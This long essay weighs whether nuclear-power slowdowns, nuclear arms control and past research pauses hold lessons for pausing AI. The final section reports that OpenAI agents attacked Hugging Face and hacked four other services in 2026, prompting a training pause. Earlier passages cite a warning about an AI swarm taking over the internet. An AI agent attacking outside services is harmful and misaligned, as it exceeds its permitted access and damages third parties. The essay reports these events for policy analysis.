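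Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"*, objected that energy efficiency and renewable sources can displace emissions more effectively than nuclear power in the near term. Kharecha and Hansen answered in *Response to Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"* that only another continuous source of electricity can readily replace a coal plant. They have the stronger case for the 1970s and 1980s, when wind and solar power hardly existed, but it is much less clear that they do for recent years. Quiggin (2023), an economist replying to Andreessen, pointed out that the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the capacity of all its nuclear plants combined. Solar panels and batteries may therefore largely fill the gap left by a reactor that isn't built today.

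Even if the 1.84 million figure is right, it measures the benefit of the reactors that people built, not the harm from the slowdown. Estimating that harm requires an estimate of how many more reactors people would have built without it.

### Life-years lost after Chernobyl

Makarin and two fellow economists tried to do this. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a badly run test and released radioactive material for about nine days. The economists compared how fast the number of reactors grew before and after the disaster in the 34 countries that have ever had a working reactor. They found that the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year afterwards. Over 38 years and 34 countries, this comes to 389 fewer reactors, with nearly all of the shortfall in democracies.

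They then used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to see how the air changed when a nuclear plant opened. Outside China, haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15 per cent. They converted this into fine-particle pollution and then into life expectancy, and estimated that each plant saved 816,058 life-years. Multiplying by 389 gives about 318 million life-years lost, of which they assigned 141 million to the United States and 33 million to Britain.

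The counterfactual assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors at the pre-1986 rate for almost four decades and burned less fossil fuel as a result. This is a very strong assumption. A reactor takes about ten years to plan and build, so the openings of the early 1980s reflected the orders of the early 1970s. American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. The number of working American reactors rose from 101 in 1986 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished old projects, then stopped rising because there were no new orders. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post that brought the study to a wider audience, wrongly says that Chernobyl ended American construction. France slowed down partly because reactors already supplied most of its electricity. Much of the gap would therefore have appeared without Chernobyl.

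The multiplication also has smaller problems. It applies a pollution estimate for whole plants to 389 individual reactors, though many plants have two or more. It also assigns each missing reactor the same number of life-years, whether it would have opened in 1990 or 2020. And American nuclear output roughly doubled between 1985 and 2010 with few additional reactors, because operators learned to keep the existing ones running for more of the year. The economists call the calculation preliminary and warn against taking the total literally. It is reasonable to conclude that the slowdown caused many deaths through dirtier air, but not to quote 318 million as the number of life-years lost.

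They also found that fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians after Chernobyl, though the statistical evidence for the increase is fairly weak. After the accident, but not before it, members of Congress who received such money were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making many more anti-nuclear speeches, but showed no new interest in other health or safety questions. An earlier summary, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), adds that the slowdown was sharper in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Competition from coal, oil and gas therefore caused part of the slowdown that Andreessen attributes to precaution.

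### Germany closed reactors that worked

Germany's exit is easier to study because politicians decided on it and it removed reactors that already existed. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed around 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors that year and the rest in stages, closing the last three in April 2023.

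Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on German electricity from 2010 to 2017, a period in which ten reactors closed. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each power plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions, and ran it once with the closures and once without. On average, Germany lost 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and other sources supplied the rest.

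They estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the closures, including higher production costs and carbon emissions, at about $12 billion a year. Deaths, valued at $7.9 million each, made up over 70 per cent of that. Their estimate of deaths implies about 21 for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear electricity, not far from Kharecha and Hansen's figure for replacing nuclear power almost entirely with coal.

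Germany raised its renewable energy targets when it decided on the closures, so it might have produced less renewable electricity without the phase-out. The economists tested this possibility by assuming 30 terawatt-hours less in that scenario. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports replaced most of the lost output even after accounting for faster investment in renewables, and that the effects lasted through 2019.

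The estimate of deaths from the smoke is less certain. When the economists used measurements from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the yearly damage from deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. In the version published under the same title, Jarvis and his co-authors (2022) put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion. The estimate of deaths could also be too low. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that it leaves out people in neighbouring countries, although smoke crosses borders and some of the replacement electricity came from abroad.

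WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives a much larger total, 24,000 early deaths by March 2026. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, but its figure covers all the closures over 15 years, or 1,600 deaths a year, so the yearly rate isn't wildly different. The yearly death toll should fall as Germany burns less coal, but as long as it burns any, the closed reactors could have displaced some of it.

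In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests this is partly because nuclear accidents are more visible than the harm from air pollution. People remember the fear after Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular death from heart or lung disease to a particular power station.

### What caution may have bought

The benefits of slowing nuclear power were fewer severe accidents, safer reactors and less material for bombs. All three are hard to measure, and only the reduction in accidents can be roughly estimated.

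The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with three famous accidents that damaged the core (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or about one every 6,700 reactor-years. If the 389 missing reactors had opened steadily over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years and, at the historical rate, had about one more severe accident. The slowdown therefore prevented perhaps one such accident. But three events are far too few for a reliable rate, and newer designs should be safer, so the true number could be zero or several.

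The harm from an accident also varies widely. Nobody has conclusively linked any death to radiation from Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl, Kharecha and Hansen cite a United Nations committee that could confidently attribute 43 deaths to radiation as of 2006. Projections of eventual cancer deaths run from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe, but they assume that even tiny doses carry a proportionate risk, which is disputed. Jarvis and colleagues cite a Japanese estimate that Fukushima cost $330 billion to $750 billion. If Germany's closures cost $12 billion a year, as they originally estimated, the closures would pay for themselves only if ten German reactors would otherwise have had an accident of that size every 28 to 63 years. The historical rate for ten reactors is about one in 670 years.

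Caution made individual reactors safer. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the other reactors of the same Soviet type, and countries tightened standards and fitted faster shutdown systems (GZERO Media, 2026). After Three Mile Island, American operators improved training and shared information about faults. Their reactors also became more reliable, with output rising from under 60 per cent of the maximum in 1980 to about 90 per cent in the 2000s. Researchers can partly measure this kind of improvement because minor incidents are common enough to count.

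But these gains came from better equipment and operation at existing plants. Halting new construction had the opposite effect, because utilities kept old reactors running longer. Makarin and colleagues used incident records to predict risk from a reactor's age and design, and found that predicted risk rose faster in democracies after Chernobyl. They cite engineering estimates that the newest designs should suffer core damage between 3 and 60 times per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 times for the older generation. These estimates are somewhat doubtful, since the actual rate of core damage has been more than ten times even the older generation's figure, but the newer designs are probably still safer.

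The hardest effect to quantify is the spread of nuclear weapons, which Kharecha and Hansen left out of their totals for that reason. A large reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, and a bomb needs only a few kilograms, though someone must first separate the plutonium chemically. Hundreds more reactors would have produced much more plutonium, but most would have been in countries that already had nuclear weapons or had promised in the nonproliferation treaty not to acquire them. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or obtain the bomb. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor, the American government targeted plutonium separation instead of reactor construction. It stopped supporting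 commercial separation at home and discouraged it abroad, and neither step required anyone to build fewer reactors. Even so, a single additional nuclear state could outweigh everything else considered here if it led to a war.

### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Andreessen is right that delay can cause deaths that nobody notices. Germany phased out nuclear power for safety, and even the low estimates put the resulting deaths at several hundred a year. Anyone who proposes to pause AI should ask who would die during the pause, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might help to find.

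Researchers could estimate the deaths caused by slowing nuclear power because coal was the likely substitute and they had measured how many people it kills. Nobody has a comparable death rate for a year without better AI models, and Andreessen's manifesto doesn't give one. Germany switched off working reactors, but a pause on more capable AI would leave today's models in use, so some of the benefits would continue. The closest nuclear equivalent is to stop ordering new plants while existing ones keep running. How much people would lose from such a pause depends on how much better the next generation of models would have been.

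The case against nuclear caution also depends on the size of the worst accident. Coal smoke kills more people every year than most projections attribute to Chernobyl over many decades. If the worst AI could do were the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei describes, it would be on the scale of Fukushima, and the nuclear comparison would count against a long delay. Many advocates of a pause fear something far worse, including human extinction, for which Heninger quotes an estimate of about 20 per cent. At anything like those odds, thousands or even millions of deaths from delay could be worth accepting. The history of reactors has no bearing on whether the odds are right, because engineers learned how often reactors fail by running hundreds of them and surviving the failures, which isn't possible if a failure kills everyone.

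Heninger's argument has a different weakness. He needs a case in which institutions held back something that companies badly wanted to build, but American utilities had largely lost interest in new reactors by 1975. AI developers still want to build, so a regulator trying to slow the industry for years would probably face much stronger resistance than the NRC did.

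## What did restraint achieve with nuclear weapons?

Governments wanted nuclear weapons far more than American utilities wanted new reactors, so nuclear weapons are a harder test of whether people can hold back a technology. Scientists and diplomats tried to restrain them before anyone had built a bomb, while only the United States had the bomb, and after several countries had it.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

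In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron hits an atom and frees more neutrons, which hit other atoms. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, he asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject.

The crucial unknown was how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, since a chain reaction needs more than one. Enrico Fermi, working on this in New York, reluctantly agreed to hold back his results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not agree to do the same. His group published in March 1939 that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in April it estimated 3.5 per split. Within days, two Hamburg scientists told the German War Ministry that a new kind of explosive might be possible.

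Secrecy worked better after the war had started. In 1940 American physicists arranged for journals to hold back papers on fission, and Fermi did not publish his finding that very pure graphite could sustain a reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. This probably delayed them, though they had other problems. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one.

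Szilard feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and he wasn't trying to prevent it altogether. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write the letter that alerted President Roosevelt. His campaign kept some knowledge from some rivals for a time, but its first attempt failed because a single laboratory refused.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and its government seriously considered giving it up. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, asked experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the experts' proposal. A United Nations authority would own all the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries would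 keep their power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a head start if the system collapsed.

The experts chose ownership because they thought inspection alone would be too weak. If countries are banned from running enrichment plants, an inspector only has to find one to show a violation, rather than prove that a country is misusing a plant it is allowed to have.

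Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch told the UN on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all atomic weapons be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, and insisted on keeping the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

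Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would not have given up its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Russians had to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

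Inspection was also a problem, because checks thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Arms control scholars call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Apart from that risk, Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept these risks. American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up quickly. Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Baruch made the veto his main issue, though the veto hardly mattered, since the only real response to a serious violation would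 have been war. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on nuclear weapons throughout the talks, although a preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* says that the attempt failed and the arms race then "ensued". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and that October a committee under Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Some members hoped that other countries would join in renouncing it. Truman went ahead, and the United States tested one in 1952. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet version, later wrote that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or as a weakness to exploit. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than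 10,000 by 1959.

### The test ban began with a pause

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, and had plainly prepared them during the pause. The United States resumed testing within weeks of the first Soviet test.

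The negotiators wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but small underground ones looked like earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three at most. The treaty of August 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

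The treaty worked well as a public-health measure. Radioactive carbon in the air, which had nearly doubled, began to fall, although France and China continued to test in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did little to stop the superpowers from improving their weapons, since each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. They signed a ban on all tests in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The United States has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

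### Inspectors and the nonproliferation treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s a president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

An inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), already existed. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953, and it opened in 1957. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, says in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear power respectable and turn attention away from the bomb. The agency had far less power than the authority Oppenheimer's group had imagined. It owned no mines or enrichment plants, and at first it inspected only what countries agreed to show it.

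The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gave the inspectors much more to do. It was signed in 1968 (*What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal*, Defense One, 2015) and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the four that Kennedy counted plus China, which had tested a bomb in 1964. These five promised to work towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material, and in return they could have civilian nuclear technology.

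Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. But Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then sought broader rights to look for undeclared sites.

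Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 25 Kennedy feared. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But that gap doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy based his warning largely on which countries would soon be able to build a bomb, and some of them might never have wanted one.

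### Limits on the superpowers' arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their own long-range weapons in 1972, when each had thousands of warheads.

| Agreement | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019 |
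| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on each side, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted missiles with several warheads. Their long-range arsenals more than doubled during the 1970s. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, says the SALT agreements did not cut arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did.

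The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, estimates that 12,187 were left in January 2026. This fall of more than 80 per cent owes much to the end of the Cold War. Some of the largest cuts were to short-range weapons in 1991, and these came from parallel promises rather than a treaty. The number of usable warheads is now rising again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there are about 130 more than a year earlier.

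When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States was not interested because it did not want to restrict itself while China was building more weapons. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that by October, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no formal limits, no unspoken understanding and no negotiations on new limits. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Trump said on 19 October he was willing to discuss disarmament with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in November. An agreement between the two leading nuclear powers lost its appeal once a third began to catch up, and the same could happen to an AI slowdown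 that covers only the top companies.

### How much did the treaty cause?

Comparing countries inside and outside the NPT is misleading, because a country that doesn't want the bomb loses little by joining, and its later restraint isn't evidence that the treaty worked. Inspections and the threat of sanctions may hold back other countries that join reluctantly. Both kinds of country look the same in the data. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link.

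In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that did not. They estimated how likely each country was to have joined, given its circumstances, and compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. Treating each country in each year as a separate observation, they estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

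The method cannot fully account for hidden ambitions, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide theirs. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but not proof.

The main rival explanation is that American alliances and pressure kept countries from building bombs. Allies under American protection had less need for a bomb, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection if they tried to build one. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 while it was trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It gave up the purchase after the United States threatened the two countries' whole security relationship. Taiwan was also a member when it pursued a bomb, and the Americans made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. But the United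 States eased its pressure on Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from even starting weapons programmes.

In South Korea and Taiwan, treaty membership alone was clearly not enough, but it probably made US pressure more effective. Inspections gave warning, and Washington could ask an ally to keep a promise that nearly every country had made, instead of demanding a special concession. The treaty likely had a real effect, though probably a smaller one than the sixfold difference suggests.

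### What made control possible

No one can make a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a garage. Enrichment takes thousands of centrifuges or a huge plant of an older type, and plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant. Only a few companies and countries supply the equipment. Governments can therefore monitor a few kinds of site and shipment rather than every physicist.

NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says an agreement may depend on detecting a significant violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. The IAEA has put numbers on the first two. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, and aims to notice within a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. Inspectors use cameras and seals, take samples, and check the accounts with a simple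 sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The method works well at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. It is weaker at a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. This helps to explain why the United States campaigned against separation plants after 1974.

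Detection also became easier for the superpowers. From 1960 American satellites could photograph Soviet missile bases, and Soviet satellites could soon photograph American ones. SALT I relied on such methods, which let each side count the other's launchers without sending anyone into the other's territory. That eased the trade-off that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

The balance of power changed too. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was still trying to build one. By the early 1970s each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so more warheads added little. Both also had reason to fear a third country's bomb. They could therefore accept limits on their own weapons and cooperate to stop other countries from getting them. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences followed the same logic, because each side's safety depended on the other remaining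 vulnerable to retaliation.

### What AI proposals copy

Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Under such a system, an international body would check whether developers follow agreed safety rules, so that countries don't have to rely on their rivals' assurances. Röhrlich warns against treating the IAEA as a blueprint, because governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. A larger difficulty is that the IAEA mainly verifies that countries without the bomb are not making one, and has no power to limit the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states. An AI agency with similar powers could check smaller countries without limiting the leading American and Chinese developers.

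Restraint could also come too late. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, counts about 25 years from the first bombs to a working nonproliferation treaty. By contrast, Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet concerned the next six to twelve months.

Other proposals compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of these chips, and few companies can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track the chips and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, and compares this to export controls on nuclear material. Such controls would limit who can build advanced AI, but not how fast the leading developers advance.

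Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose controlling chips to stop the leaders too. Their "Compute Pause Button" would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. A registry would track chips from the factory onwards, governments would license buyers and could cap production, and hardware inside the chips would block forbidden training runs. They admit that some of this hardware isn't ready. They also expect models of the same ability to need less computation over time, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Limits on plutonium don't have this problem, because a gram of it is as dangerous now as it was in 1945.

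Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not trust a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and that without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other and continue in secret. They propose deterrence by threatened sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to gain total dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with spying and covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. They think this threat would deter every country from trying, and could postpone AI far more capable than people, with no need for a long treaty negotiation.

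Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, it threatens to strike before a rival finishes an AI project, so it has to know how far the project has got. That is closer to a preventive strike, which some Americans urged against the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the United States had too few bombs and knew too little about where to aim them, and that the public did not want another war. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, which inspectors later uncovered.

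Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that mutual assured destruction restrained the arms race. It may well have prevented a nuclear war, but the arsenals kept growing for two decades after each side could destroy the other. They expect data centres to be easier to find and damage than bomb factories were. If they are right, their proposal has a better chance of restraining an AI race. They acknowledge that governments would still have to settle which projects justify an attack, and a mistake could start a war.

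### Which of these would an AI pause resemble?

Restraint slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and eventually reduced the largest arsenals. It did not prevent the bomb's invention or stop the first two nuclear powers from racing to build more and bigger weapons. It succeeded mostly by stopping countries that were behind, and the strongest countries did much of the enforcing.

A pause on AI would be more like the failed attempts at nuclear restraint, because it would ask the leaders to stop. An American company that pauses alone is doing what Oppenheimer's committee recommended on the hydrogen bomb, and has to hope that its rivals won't take advantage of it. A worldwide pause with control over chips would resemble the Baruch Plan. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post written with AI in mind, suggests that the plan's failure shows limited,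 targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Export controls on chips are enforcement of that limited kind and resemble the nonproliferation treaty, but they are not a pause.

The closest match for an agreed AI pause is the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. It shows that hostile rivals can stop at the same time for nearly three years without a treaty, but also that one side can use the time to prepare. For an American and Chinese pause to last longer, each government would need a way to detect secret training runs and would have to fear the next generation of AI more than it fears falling behind. In 1946, Stalin and Truman had no way to check on each other and did not fear the weapon enough. Their successors met both conditions only after more than a decade of building bombs.

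## What have pauses on research achieved?

In the decades after the nuclear test pause, biologists halted some of their own experiments several times, and in 2026 AI developers did the same. These halts were much narrower than the worldwide pause that some campaigners want, but they show how people have used the time a halt gave them.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

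In July 1974 Berg and ten others, writing for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The request was voluntary and, as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. It left other experiments open, though it urged caution with animal DNA. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 survey by Jeffrey Heninger, incorrectly describes the request as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

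About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California seven months later. They replaced the halt with a scale that required stronger containment for experiments judged riskier. Containment included biological measures, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They kept a ban on the most dangerous work, such as copying genes from the deadliest microbes. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scale into binding guidelines for the scientists it paid.

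The halt delayed a few kinds of experiment by months, and the guidelines slowed others for longer, but neither stopped the industry. Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. The NIH began to relax the rules around that time, as tests suggested the danger was smaller than Berg had feared.

The halt probably prevented few accidents, but it gave biologists time to write rules that they were willing to follow and could loosen as they learned more. It could not restrain a government working in secret. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden programme that used genetic engineering to make biological weapons.

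### Dangerous viruses, 2014 to 2017 and 2025

In 2011 two laboratories, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Accidents at government laboratories revived safety concerns in 2014, when dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control may have been exposed to live anthrax and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

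In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later exempted around half of them. During the pause, a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific wrote a study of about 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits of the research, and an advisory board held public meetings. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department set up a panel to review such projects before they were funded.

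All this deliberation had a modest result. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years because officials referred few to it. The result also depended heavily on the definition of a dangerous experiment. In 2016 the NIH decided that work on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York group with partners in Wuhan, fell outside the pause. The rules also covered only federally funded research, so privately funded laboratories could continue.

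President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025. He ended federal funding for dangerous virus research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it at home until officials wrote a new policy. The officials had 120 days and missed the deadline. The researchers who had to stop could do nothing to end the suspension, because it depended on officials finishing the policy.

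### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules could come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, but life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

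The 38 scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the project. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers argued about how far short of a whole bacterium the work should stop. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and many chemists want to keep making them. Researchers find it harder to agree on the mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins, because it would help with drugs but also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

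This restraint has been easy so far because no company was about to sell mirror bacteria, and chemists can make the useful molecules without them. It will be tested if somebody gets close enough to making the bacteria to want to finish.

### The letter that nobody followed

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a charity that works on dangers from technology, wanted developers to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. It asked governments to impose the pause if developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

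No leading developer agreed to pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. In July Musk launched his own AI company.

Berg's letter asked biologists to put off a few precisely defined experiments, whereas the 2023 letter asked rival companies to put off their next main product. There was no agreed way to measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, and because OpenAI was ahead, the other companies would have had to stop before catching up. The letter produced no pause, but it drew public attention to the risks and may have helped bring about the British government's AI safety summit that November.

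### The pauses of 2026

AI companies eventually stopped some of their work because their own models had caused trouble. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let individual jobs restart as engineers made them safe.

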